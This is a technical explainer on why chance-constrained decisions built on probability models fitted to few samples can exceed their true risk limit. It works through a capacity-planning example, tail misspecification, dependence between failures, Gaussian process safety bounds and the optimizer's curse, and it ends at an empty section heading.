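# Why decisions based on a probability model learned from few samples can look safe and break the true chance constraint

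## What a chance constraint requires and where the learned model enters

A chance constraint in an optimisation problem requires that a design fail with at most a stated probability. For example, an electricity utility wants the cheapest set of power plants that will meet demand, but no affordable set covers every possible combination of cold weather and broken generators. So the utility decides in advance what small probability of a shortfall it will accept, then looks for the cheapest design that stays within that limit. Retailers use the same approach to set stock levels, and insurers use it to set the capital they hold against claims.

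*Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) formulated the first chance-constrained problem, to schedule the production of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) gave a more general treatment. Much of the work over the next decades assumed a particular family of probability distributions for the uncertain quantities. A planner today is more likely to have a probability model fitted to past observations by machine learning. If there are few observations, the optimiser can return a design that meets the limit according to the model but exceeds it in reality.

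### The problem in symbols

Let x be the design, c(x) its cost, and V(x) its true violation probability, meaning the probability that x fails under the real distribution of whatever is uncertain. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, write the problem in a form equivalent to this:

minimise c(x) subject to V(x) ≤ ε

The number ε is the risk limit. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) gives 0.05 or less as the typical choice for cautious decision makers. Some fields set far stricter limits. *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Gerrard and Tsanakas, 2010) cites acceptable overtopping probabilities of between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000 for Dutch coastal defences.

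A single (or individual) chance constraint limits the probability of one kind of failure, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one of several failures happens. If two towns each run short with probability 5%, independently of each other, then at least one runs short with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. One safe way to enforce a joint limit of 5% is to divide it, say 2.5% for each town, because the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. Geng and Xie point out that a good division is usually hard to find, and that a poor one makes the design needlessly expensive.

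The problem is hard even for a planner who knows the real distribution. Computing V(x) generally requires integrating over many uncertain quantities at once, which is intractable at high accuracy, and the designs that satisfy the constraint often form a non-convex region that is hard to search. Geng and Xie name a single constraint with Gaussian uncertainty as perhaps the only case that avoids both difficulties. The choice of model therefore depends partly on what a solver can handle.

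### A capacity to choose

A small example, simple enough to recompute on a pocket calculator, will serve throughout. A planner must choose a capacity x, and the design fails when demand exceeds x. Every unit of capacity costs money, so the planner wants the smallest x that keeps the probability of failure at or below 5%. Demand follows an exponential distribution with a true mean of 100: low values are common, high values get steadily rarer, and the probability of exceeding x is

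V(x) = exp(−x/100)

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x = 100 × ln 20, which is about 300. That is the right answer.

The planner does not know that the mean is 100. Suppose, generously, that the planner knows the distribution is exponential and has ten past demands: 5, 13, 22, 35, 50, 68, 92, 122, 163 and 230. The standard (maximum-likelihood) estimate of an exponential distribution's mean is the sample average, which here is 80. Under the fitted model, the probability of failure is exp(−x/80). The planner sets this to 0.05 and gets x = 80 × ln 20, about 240.

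At a capacity of 240, the true violation probability is exp(−2.4), or 9.1%, nearly twice the limit. Nothing in the planner's data would reveal this, since the largest recorded demand is 230 and the chosen capacity would have met every recorded demand. About 28% of ten-sample datasets from this distribution have an average of 80 or lower, so this dataset is not unusual.

This is a plug-in decision, in which the planner treats the fitted model as the true distribution. Gerrard and Tsanakas analyse the same rule for an insurer that sets its capital from a handful of past losses. If m is the sample average, the plug-in capacity is m × ln(1/ε), and its true violation probability is ε raised to the power m/100. With ε = 0.05 and m = 80, this gives the 9.1% above. With m = 120, the planner builds 360 units, 60 more than the limit requires, and fails only 2.7% of the time. Averaged over datasets,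 the rule still fails more often than its limit allows.

### Three violation probabilities

There is often one more step between the data and the decision. Large planning problems usually go to solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, which accept only linear expressions and whole-number variables. A curve such as exp(−x/80) is neither, so someone must replace it with something simpler before the solver can start. That leaves three quantities to keep apart:

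- V(x), the true violation probability;
- V_M(x), the violation probability according to the fitted model, computed exactly;
- V_S(x), the approximation of V_M(x) that the solver actually works with.

Cuadrado, Takrouri and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Probabilistic Models for Investment Planning*, compare all three in a problem about solar and battery capacity. They estimate how often a design meets demand from their largest set of simulated days, which stands in for the truth. They compute the same probability exactly from a trained model, then with two simplified versions that a solver can use. They call the computed reliability exact only "given the learned model".

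The capacity example shows how the three can differ. Suppose the solver accepts only straight lines. We could replace the model's curve between x = 160 and x = 320 with the straight line joining its two end points, which lies above the curve and so overstates the model's risk. Or we could use the tangent at x = 160, which lies below the curve and understates it. In each case the solver returns the smallest capacity at which the risk given by the straight line reaches 5%.

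| What the solver uses | Capacity chosen | V_S | V_M | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's exact curve | 240 | 5% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Line joining two points of the curve | 277 | 5% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| Tangent to the curve | 210 | 5% | 7.2% | 12.2% |

All three designs break the true limit, and the solver would report all three as just meeting it. That is the failure in its exact form. At the chosen design x,

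V_S(x) ≤ ε and V(x) > ε

The gap between the two numbers splits into parts with different causes:

V(x) − V_S(x) = [V(x) − V_M(x)] + [V_M(x) − V_S(x)]

The last bracket is the encoding error, which comes from simplifying the model for the solver. The bracket before it, the difference between the truth and the model, combines estimation error and misspecification. Estimation error comes from having few samples and shrinks as more arrive. Misspecification would remain even with unlimited data, because the chosen family of models does not contain the true distribution. The capacity example has no misspecification, since the planner correctly assumed an exponential distribution, but the design still fails too often.

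The parts can also offset one another. In the middle row of the table, an encoding error of 1.9 percentage points in the cautious direction offsets more than half of the estimation error, so a planner who improved the encoding but not the model would end up with a riskier design. More computing power can reduce the encoding error but not the estimation error.

### Which models people fit

Four families of model are common in this work. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell curves, which lets the distribution have several peaks. *On Solving Chance-Constrained Models with Gaussian Mixture Distribution* (Dey, Mehrotra and Subramanyam, 2025) handles problems with up to a thousand random coefficients and fifteen bell curves. The method replaces the normal distribution function with straight segments. One version admits only designs that meet the constraint under the mixture, and another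 admits all of those and some more. The paper also proves how many segments suffice for any desired accuracy. This guarantee relates V_S to V_M but does not cover V, because the paper takes the mixture as given.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that reversibly transforms a standard bell-shaped distribution into one that resembles the data. *Least Squares and Marginal Log-Likelihood Model Predictive Control using Normalizing Flows* (Cramer, 2024) uses a flow to supply the chance constraints for controlling a chemical reactor. Cramer notes that flows converge to the correct density for an infinite sample, and he restricts his analysis to cases where data are abundant or a simulator can produce them. In *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (2026), a flow trained on historical records defines the set of conditions that a system should be able to withstand. The transformation preserves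 probability, so the set has a known probability under the flow, but its probability under the real distribution may differ.

Requiring a quantity to stay below a limit with probability 95% is the same as requiring its 95% quantile to stay below the limit. Quantile regression can therefore learn that quantile directly, as a function of the design, without modelling the rest of the distribution. Alcántara and Ruiz (2022), in *On data-driven chance constraint learning for mixed-integer optimization problems*, do this with regressions and decision trees that a linear solver can accept. The training penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up to the 95% level. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) uses neural networks that predict quantiles to replace a computationally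 demanding calculation of later costs in a two-stage planning problem.

Cuadrado and colleagues use the last family, sum-product networks (SPNs). An SPN builds a large distribution from weighted sums and products of small ones, structured so that a computer can calculate probabilities under the model exactly.

### Two promises about the true risk

The chosen design depends on the dataset, so a different sample of ten demands would have led to a different capacity. A claim that a procedure "keeps the risk below 5%" can therefore mean two things, which people often confuse.

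The average promise is that the violation probability, averaged over all the datasets the planner might have drawn, is at most ε. The confidence promise is that V(x) ≤ ε holds with probability at least 1 − β over those datasets, where β, the confidence parameter, is the allowed probability of ending up with a design that breaks the constraint. With D for the dataset and x(D) for the design it leads to:

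average promise: E_D[V(x(D))] ≤ ε

confidence promise: Pr_D[V(x(D)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − β

Gerrard and Tsanakas explain that a regulator would care about the average failure probability across datasets, while a single insurer would care about the probability given its own dataset. The regulator oversees many insurers, each with its own data, so the average is the fraction of them it should expect to fail. The insurer has one dataset and one fixed amount of capital, which is either enough or too little. A utility about to build one power station is in the insurer's position. If its station is undersized, it doesn't benefit from other datasets that would have led to oversized ones.

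The promises differ substantially even in the capacity example. A formula in Gerrard and Tsanakas implies that a planner with ten samples can keep the average promise exactly, at 5%, by multiplying the sample average by 3.49 instead of ln 20 (about 3.00). With this multiplier, roughly 36% of datasets still produce a capacity whose true violation probability is above 5%. Keeping the average promise does ensure that at most half of all datasets lead to a violation probability above 10%, because otherwise the average would exceed 5%.

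The confidence promise does not imply the average one either. Suppose a procedure returns a design with a violation probability of exactly 5% for 95 datasets in 100, and a design that always violates the constraint for the other five. The procedure satisfies the confidence promise with β = 5%, but its average violation probability is 9.75%.

The names for these two kinds of guarantee vary between literatures. In *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) call the average kind "marginal" and the confidence kind "conditional" or "PAC" (probably approximately correct). They say that research on chance constraints had not explored the marginal kind, though Gerrard and Tsanakas had already computed such an average for insurers. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses "training-conditional" for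 the confidence kind. When a paper says only "with 95% probability", the reader should check whether the 95% refers to future demand, the draw of the dataset, or both.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated over a given set of cases if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies in that set. For example, if a model is calibrated over a hundred designs, the designs it gives a 5% risk of failure fail about 5% of the time.

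The set of cases is part of the definition, and it is easy to choose one that has little to do with the decision. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied constraints that a model learns from a simulator. The uncertainty there is in the learned constraint rather than in something like future demand, but the same problem arises. They added a safety margin, tuned on data not used to fit the model, so that the padded prediction would be on the safe side for about 90% of randomly drawn designs. In the worst case, the same margin was sufficient for only 17% of the designs that an optimiser returned.

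## Fitting a model to few samples and how rare failures get underestimated

In the capacity example, the plug-in rule exceeds its limit on average, even though the exponential family is correct and the planner doesn't compare alternative designs. Gerrard and Tsanakas calculated the exact excess, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

### The exponential case, step by step

Let θ be the true mean demand (100 in the example), m the average of the n past demands, and L = ln(1/ε), which is about 3.00 when the limit ε is 5%.

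1. As before, the planner builds a capacity of m × L, where the true violation probability is exp(−mL/θ).
2. Since m is the sum of the past demands divided by n, this exponential is a product of n factors, one for each past demand D: exp(−(L/n) × D/θ).
3. The past demands are independent, so the average of the product over all possible datasets equals the product of the averages.
4. The ratio D/θ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. For such a variable U, the average of exp(−tU) is the integral of exp(−tu) × exp(−u) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + t). Here t = L/n.

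Multiplying n of these averages together gives

E_D[V(x(D))] = [1 + (1/n) ln(1/ε)]^(−n)

The formula does not depend on the true mean, so a planner can calculate the excess failure rate before seeing any data. This excess comes entirely from estimation error. With ten samples, a planner who aims for a 5% failure rate gets 7.3% on average. Aiming for 0.5% gives 1.4%, and aiming for 0.1% gives 0.52%, more than five times the limit. As n grows, the formula approaches ε, and with a hundred samples the 5% rule fails 5.2% of the time.

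### Why the errors do not cancel

The sample average is unbiased, so over many datasets the planner's capacity averages 100 × ln 20, or about 300 units, which is the right answer. The problem comes instead from the shape of V(x) = exp(−x/100), which is convex and falls steeply at first, then flattens out.

The two plug-in capacities worked out earlier, 240 and 360, are 60 units below and above the correct capacity of 300. The first raises the failure probability by 4.1 percentage points, while the second lowers it by only 2.3. A planner who used each half the time would have the correct capacity on average, but a failure probability of 5.9% instead of 5%.

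Real datasets vary more than that. With ten samples, 10% of datasets lead to a true violation probability above 15%, and another 10% lead to one below 1.5%. About 54% of datasets give too low a capacity, because the exponential distribution is skewed and its sample averages fall below the true mean slightly more often than above it. The median dataset leads to a violation probability of 5.5%, so most of the gap between 5% and 7.3% comes from a minority of datasets with much higher violation probabilities.

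The convexity argument also gives a rule of thumb for the average excess, which is roughly half the curvature of V at the right capacity times the variance of the planner's capacity. The curvature is ε/θ² and the variance is L²θ²/n, so the excess is about L²/(2n) times the limit. To keep the average excess within a tenth of the limit, a planner needs about 45 samples for a limit of 5%, 106 for 1% and 240 for 0.1%. The approximation is good at these sample sizes but underestimates the excess at much smaller ones.

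If the capacity is fixed in advance, the fitted model does not understate the risk on average. *Maximum Lq-Likelihood Estimation* (Ferrari and Yang, 2010) reports simulations that used samples from an exponential distribution to estimate the probability of exceeding a fixed level. The true probability was 1%, and with 15 samples the maximum-likelihood estimate averaged 1.35%, with a standard deviation of 1.48%. The plug-in rule still fails because it chooses the capacity from the same data. Datasets that make demand look low lead to a small capacity, and the extra capacity from datasets that make demand look high reduces the risk too little to compensate. At the chosen capacity, the model's estimate of the risk is exactly 5% for every dataset, but the true risk averages 7.3%.

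### A second unknown parameter

Suppose instead that demand is Gaussian and the planner doesn't know its mean or its standard deviation σ. The planner computes the sample mean m and the sample standard deviation s (with the usual n − 1 divisor) and builds x = m + zs, where z is 1.645 for a 5% limit. The design fails if the next demand Y exceeds x, that is, if (Y − m)/s > z.

If the planner knew both parameters, the left-hand side would follow a standard Gaussian distribution and would exceed z exactly 5% of the time. Two things spread it out. The sample mean has its own error, so the variance of Y − m is σ²(1 + 1/n) rather than σ². The planner also divides by s, which is sometimes much smaller than σ. Together they mean that (Y − m)/(s√(1 + 1/n)) follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. If T stands for a variable with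 that distribution, then

E_D[V(x(D))] = Pr[T > z/√(1 + 1/n)]

The average failure probability again does not depend on the true parameters. With ten samples, it is about 7.6% for a limit of 5%, 2.7% for a limit of 1%, and 0.8% for a limit of 0.1%. Gerrard and Tsanakas use the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which is slightly smaller because it divides by n instead of n − 1. This raises the average failure probability to 3.2% for the 1% limit and to 1.0% for the 0.1% limit, which is ten times the intended level.

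They also simulated the Weibull distribution, which insurers like because its second parameter can make the tail heavier or lighter. In the table below, each fitted family contains the true distribution, and the fit uses maximum likelihood.

| Limit | Fitted family | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exponential | 2.26% | 1.59% | 1.22% | 1.11% |
| 1% | Gaussian | 3.23% | 1.97% | 1.35% | 1.17% |
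| 1% | Weibull | 5.31% | 2.37% | 1.46% | 1.24% |
| 0.1% | Exponential | 0.52% | 0.26% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| 0.1% | Gaussian | 1.04% | 0.42% | 0.20% | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | Weibull | 3.24% | 0.75% | 0.27% | 0.17% |

The exponential distribution is a Weibull distribution with its shape parameter set to 1, and the Weibull figures hold whatever the true parameters are, so they also apply to the planner in the capacity example. If that planner fits a Weibull distribution instead of assuming an exponential one, the average failure probability for a 1% limit and ten samples rises from 2.3% to 5.3%. Neither model is misspecified, but the planner now has to estimate two parameters instead of one from the same ten samples. Part of the increase comes from the fitting method, since Gerrard and Tsanakas get 3.1% in the same case with an estimator based on weighted averages of the sorted data.

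People use the plug-in rule where a failure is more serious than a stock shortage. In *Stochastic Optimal Control For Gaussian Disturbances with Unknown Mean and Variance*, Priore and Oishi study how to steer vehicles and satellites under random disturbances. They criticise earlier methods that treat estimated parameters as the true values, because the resulting manoeuvres can be unsafe.

### When the limit tightens as the data grow

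Enough data will make the plug-in rule harmless for any fixed limit, but planners with more data often want stricter limits, and then the extra data may not help. Henkes, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models*, analyse this case for an insurer that faces a long run of gains and losses and is ruined if its accumulated losses ever exceed its capital buffer. Lundberg's inequality bounds the probability of ruin with a buffer x by exp(−γx), where γ depends on the distribution of gains and losses. An insurer that knew γ would hold ln(1/ε)/γ, which has the same form as the planner's capacity with 1/γ in place of the mean.

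The plug-in insurer estimates γ from n past observations. Henkes and colleagues set the limit at ε = exp(−cn), which shrinks by the same factor with each extra observation, and study how fast the probability of ruin falls as n grows. They count both the chance of a misleading dataset and the chance of bad luck afterwards, so theirs is a version of the average promise. They prove that the rate is below the target c for every value of c.

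Suppose the past data happen to look like a distribution slightly safer than the true one, by an amount h. The probability of such a dataset shrinks exponentially with n, at a rate proportional to h², while the insurer's buffer shrinks in proportion to h. When h is small, h² is much smaller than h, so the reduction in the buffer outweighs the improbability of the dataset. Ruin is therefore most likely to happen when mildly misleading past data are followed by a moderately bad future.

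In the exponential formula, ε = exp(−cn), so L/n equals c and the average failure probability becomes (1 + c)^(−n), or exp(−n ln(1 + c)). Since ln(1 + c) is always smaller than c, this probability is above the limit. If c is 0.1, the planner exceeds the limit by a factor of 1.3 with 50 samples, 1.6 with 100 and about 10 with 500. The ratio to watch is therefore c = ln(1/ε)/n, which measures how strict the limit is for the data available. With ten samples and a limit of 5%, the limit requires an exponent of 0.30 per sample, and the rule achieves only 0.26.

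Henkes and colleagues ran an experiment with n = 50, in which each period's net loss followed a Gaussian distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. For each of three rules, they averaged the Lundberg bound over simulated histories and divided the resulting safety exponent by its target, so a ratio of 1 means the rule met its target. The plug-in rule scored below 1. A rule that allowed for estimation error within the Gaussian family scored close to 1, and a rule that protected against a much wider class of distributions scored above 1. Because the last rule is slow to compute, they used 500 histories per run for it and 50,000 for each of the other two. The experiment measures an upper bound on the probability of ruin, not the probability itself, but it shows that the plug-in rule falls short even at an ordinary sample size.

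### Datasets without failures

In all the examples so far, every observation helps to estimate the tail. An ordinary demand of 68 affects the estimated chance of a demand above 300, because the exponential family links the two. Flexible models such as Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows can change the tail without changing the rest of the distribution, so their tail estimates depend mainly on observations in the tail, and a small dataset may not contain any.

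If a design fails 5% of the time, 20 independent samples contain no failure with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If it fails 1% of the time, that probability is 82%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a planner needs 59 samples at the 5% failure rate and 299 at the 1% rate. If the samples contain no failures, the model's tail depends on what its designers chose for the shape of its components, the smoothing and the starting values for training.

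Methods that don't assume a distribution's shape can also have this problem. One popular formulation enforces the chance constraint for every distribution with a given mean and covariance. For a single uncertain demand and a limit of 5%, it sets the capacity 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.64 for a Gaussian. Comden, Zamzam and Bernstein (2021) point out in *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* that practitioners often use the sample mean and sample covariance in place of the true values. The guarantee then no longer holds, because both estimates are random.

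Suppose demand each day is independently 100 with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1. With the true mean of 110 and standard deviation of 30, the formula gives a capacity of about 241, which is enough for even the high-demand days. But 12% of 20-day records contain no high-demand day. In those records the sample standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a capacity of 100, and the design fails on 10% of days. This is again estimation error, since a long enough record would correct it.

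### Light-tailed models of heavy-tailed data

More data cannot correct a family that has the wrong tail. Suppose that the planner still fits an exponential distribution but that real demand has a heavier tail with the same mean of 100:

Pr(demand > x) = (1 + x/200)^(−3)

Give the planner unlimited data, so that the estimated mean is exactly right and no estimation error remains.

| Limit | Capacity | True violation probability |
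|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 10.0% |
| 5% | 300 | 6.4% |
| 1% | 461 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 691 | 1.1% |

The wrong model gives almost exactly the right answer at a limit of 10%, but it is off by a factor of eleven at 0.1%. A planner who checked it against ordinary days would find a tolerable fit and no sign of the error in rarer events.

A heavy tail increases the probability of failure only when the fitted family lacks it. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that the average failure probability stays the same when a known increasing function transforms the data, the future demand and the fitted family alike. For example, raising e to the power of an exponential variable gives a Pareto variable, whose tail is far heavier, but the formula [1 + (1/n) ln(1/ε)]^(−n) applies to both. The Gaussian figures likewise apply to the lognormal distribution.

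Many normalizing flows lack heavy tails. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, define a variable X as heavy-tailed if the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. Gaussian and exponential distributions are therefore light-tailed, while Pareto and Student's t distributions are heavy-tailed. They restate a theorem by Jaini and colleagues (2020) that a Lipschitz transformation of a light-tailed variable is also light-tailed. A transformation is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. Jaini and colleagues also proved that several popular kinds of flow are Lipschitz. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, extends the point to other generative models that start from Gaussian noise, including diffusion models, because their networks are usually Lipschitz too.

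In one dimension, the reason is that the flow needs an input at least t/K units from zero to produce an output t units from the centre. Gaussian noise is that far from zero with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2K²)), which eventually falls below any negative power of t and below the exponential curve exp(−t/100). Such a flow would therefore also underestimate the far tail of demand in the capacity example.

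How much this matters depends on the limit. The factor K can be large enough for a flow to follow a heavy tail as far as the data reach, so the theorem matters only beyond that point. Twenty samples reach roughly to the level that demand exceeds 5% of the time, so a limit of 5% is at the edge of the data and a limit of 0.1% is far beyond it. A density can be accurate over 99.9% of the probability and still be wrong by a large factor in the remaining 0.1%, so the problem remains despite Cramer's remark that flows converge to the correct density with unlimited data.

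One way to give a flow heavier tails is to start from Student's t noise instead of Gaussian noise, but Hickling and Prangle find that neural networks train poorly on inputs with extreme values. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows* raises another difficulty with heavy-tailed noise. Hickling and Prangle keep the Gaussian noise and add a last layer that stretches the tails.

That 2025 paper explains that when a flow mixes several quantities through linear layers, the heaviest tail spreads to every quantity mixed with it, so the model can no longer represent light tails for those quantities.

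A model with an adjustable tail also needs data to set the adjustment. Pachebat calls numerical estimates of tail weight notoriously unstable and avoids relying on their exact values by taking logarithms of the heavy-tailed quantities before training. In tests on simulated data with very heavy tails, each model had 10,000 training samples. Pachebat's method had a median error of 20% to 27% in the average size of the worst 1% of outcomes, depending on the number of dimensions, compared with 42% to 88% for three earlier methods designed for heavy tails. A planner with 20 samples who replaces a light-tailed model with one of these reduces misspecification but adds estimation error.

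### Failures that come together

For a joint chance constraint, the model must also represent the dependence between failures correctly. Whether an error in that dependence leads to overestimating or underestimating the probability of failure depends on what counts as a failure.

When a constraint fails if at least one of several towns runs short, a model that wrongly treats the towns as independent does little harm, provided that the probability for each town is right. If such a model gives a joint violation probability of 5%, the separate probabilities add up to at most −ln 0.95, or 5.13%, and the true joint probability cannot exceed their sum. Wrongly treating independent towns as dependent is worse. For the two independent towns of the earlier example, a model fitted to a few bad days might have them always running short together, and it would then give 5% for the pair instead of 9.75%.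 Priore and Oishi avoid having to model the dependence by dividing up the joint limit, which is safe under any dependence.

With backup equipment the danger is reversed, because the system fails only when everything fails at once. Suppose cold snaps occur on 10% of days. On those days, each of two power plants fails with probability one half, independently of the other, and on other days neither fails. Each plant then fails on 5% of days overall. A model that assumes the plants fail independently gives a 0.25% chance of a double failure, but the true chance is 2.5%. This error may not be visible in the data, since 60% of 20-day records contain no double failure.

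Some models cannot represent this kind of dependence in the extremes. The Gaussian copula, a common way to link several quantities, gives them the dependence pattern of a multivariate Gaussian while leaving their individual distributions free. Pachebat lists it as asymptotically independent, which means that for any correlation short of perfect, the chance that one quantity is extreme given that another is extreme falls towards zero as the thresholds for "extreme" move outwards. A planner can therefore match every correlation in the data and still have a model in which the worst events almost never coincide. This is misspecification, whereas failing to notice the cold snaps in a short record, with a model that could have represented them, is estimation error.

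### Choosing a model by its average likelihood

Modellers usually fit and compare flexible models by likelihood. For example, Hickling and Prangle describe the standard way to fit a flow as choosing the parameters that maximise the sum of the model's log density over the data points. Ordinary likelihood gives all observations the same weight, as Ferrari and Yang note. A region that holds 5% of the data therefore contributes about 5% of the terms in the sum, even if the decision depends only on that region.

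Consider two models that differ only in how much probability they place above some threshold. The first has the correct 5%. The second has 2.5%, with the missing half spread evenly over the rest of the distribution. Using the second model would halve the apparent risk, but its average log-likelihood is lower by only

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.975) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.025) ≈ 0.010

per observation. If the modeller compares them on 20 fresh samples, the expected difference in total is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.70. The wrong model wins whenever none of the 20 samples lies above the threshold, which happens 36% of the time. One sample above the threshold is enough to reverse the result. Likelihood does punish a model severely for an extreme event that it considered nearly impossible, but only if the event is in the data.

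More data would identify the right candidate here, because one of the two is correct. If every candidate is wrong, likelihood favours the one that fits best on average, which may have a poor tail. In the heavy-tailed example above, maximum likelihood with unlimited data matched the mean exactly but left the 0.1% limit wrong by a factor of eleven. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) also argues, in a different setting, that maximum likelihood finds the best version of the model it is given without indicating that the model itself is a bad choice.

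### Models that report their own uncertainty

A model's uncertainty estimates can also be wrong, because they come from the same few samples. Ferrari and Yang computed 95% confidence intervals for their 1% tail probability, using 15 samples and the correct exponential family. Intervals from the standard large-sample formula contained the true value only 81% of the time. Intervals from two versions of the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled or simulated datasets, contained it 88% and 93% of the time.

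The best-studied case is the Gaussian process, a model of an unknown function. From noisy measurements, it estimates the function's value at every input and gives a standard deviation for each estimate. An engineer might use one to predict how well a machine will perform at untried settings. The uncertainty is about a fixed function rather than a random future demand, but the bounds built from these estimates and standard deviations are likewise supposed to keep the chance of an unsafe choice below a stated level.

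The standard deviations depend on a few hyperparameters, such as the length scale, which is the distance over which the function's values remain similar. Software usually picks these by maximum likelihood and then computes the standard deviations as if the picked values were the true ones, which is a plug-in decision. If the fitted length scale is too long, distant measurements get too much weight and the standard deviations are too small. Johnson and colleagues note that the theory behind maximum likelihood assumes a correct model, independent observations and plenty of data, and that many engineering problems meet none of these conditions. *NOSTRA* (2025), a method for optimising with scarce and noisy data, addresses problems with fewer than ten samples per input dimension, where the likelihood is often flat at its maximum over a range of hyperparameters, so the data do not determine a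 single value.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when safety depends on such bounds. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying settings one at a time and is supposed to avoid any whose performance falls below a threshold. SafeOpt relies on an interval around the Gaussian process's prediction, with a half-width of β standard deviations. Theory gives a formula for β that, with high probability, makes the interval contain the true function at every setting simultaneously. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, all existing implementations instead used a rule of thumb, commonly a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4.

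They generated 100 random functions and drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, the true function left the interval somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. This count varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The measurements came from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the interval, so some of the violations may lie far from any data. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

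Fiedler and colleagues gave the model the correct kernel (the formula for how strongly nearby values of the function resemble each other) and the correct length scale, and each dataset in the first test was fairly large. The failures therefore come from the rule of thumb for β, not from fitting hyperparameters to few points. Most engineers work in less favourable conditions. In practice the software also adjusts the hyperparameters as it runs, and Fiedler and colleagues warn that mismatched hyperparameters can put the true function outside the class that the theory covers, even if the kernel is of the right type. They leave open how large this effect is.

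Using the theoretical formula for β restores the guarantee, but the formula requires an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of how large and wiggly the function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive such a bound from the knowledge they usually have, and report significant safety violations when the assumed bound is too small.

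An error bound must also account for uncertainty in the model's hyperparameters, so a single best-fitting value is not enough. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) constructs a bound that covers every length scale between a lower and an upper value, and the bound is valid if the true length scale lies between them. With fewer data, the two values have to be further apart, which makes the bound wider.

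## Optimising over the fitted model and why the chosen design is riskier than its estimate

In the capacity example, the planner reads one capacity off one fitted curve. Most planning problems offer far more choice. A utility can combine solar panels, batteries, gas turbines and power lines in thousands of ways, and the error in the model's risk estimate varies between combinations. An optimiser that looks for the cheapest combination within the risk limit tends to choose one whose risk the model underestimates. This selection effect can appear even when each estimate is unbiased on its own.

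### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect for decision makers who want the option with the highest value. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three projects are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates their values with independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the decision maker picks the project with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate exceeds the project's true value by 0.85. With ten projects, the average excess is 1.54.

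The projects don't have to be equally good. Let j be the project with the highest estimate and k the project that is truly best. Then

estimate(j) − value(j) ≥ estimate(j) − value(k) ≥ estimate(k) − value(k)

The left-hand inequality holds because no project has a higher true value than k, and the right-hand one holds because no project has a higher estimate than j. Which project is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so if the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero. The disappointment on the left therefore averages zero or more.

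A similar bias arises when the options form a continuum. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, consider decisions that minimise the sample average of an objective. On average, this minimised value is no higher than the true objective value of the chosen decision, and usually it is lower. In their test on a 40-dimensional portfolio problem with 100 samples, the objective measured the portfolio's risk, and the sample average understated its true value.

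### From values to risk limits

A chance constraint changes the argument, because the optimiser gains nothing from a design with an especially low estimated risk. The estimate only has to be within the limit. The bias comes in through cost:

1. Estimated risks contain errors, so some designs pass even though they break the true limit.
2. Cheaper designs are usually riskier, so the designs that break the limit are mostly at the cheap end.
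3. The optimiser takes the cheapest design that passes.
4. An unsafe design that passes by mistake therefore usually beats every safe design on price.

The last step has an exact version. Call the cheapest design that meets the true limit the true optimum. Every design that costs less must break the limit, since otherwise it would be the optimum itself. If even one of these cheaper designs passes, the optimiser returns that design or another one that costs no more, and this also breaks the limit. So

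Pr_D[V(x(D)) > ε] ≥ Pr_D[at least one design cheaper than the true optimum passes]

This holds for any risk estimate, biased or not. The right-hand side never decreases as the set of candidates with low objective values grows.

Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, explain why an estimated constraint needs a safety margin. If the true optimum has a risk exactly at the limit, the optimiser's design probably has an estimated risk at the limit too. Any underestimate then means that the design's true risk exceeds the limit, and this happens with significant probability. The problem may not arise if the true optimum is well inside the limit, but the planner can't know that beforehand.

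### Twenty unsafe designs

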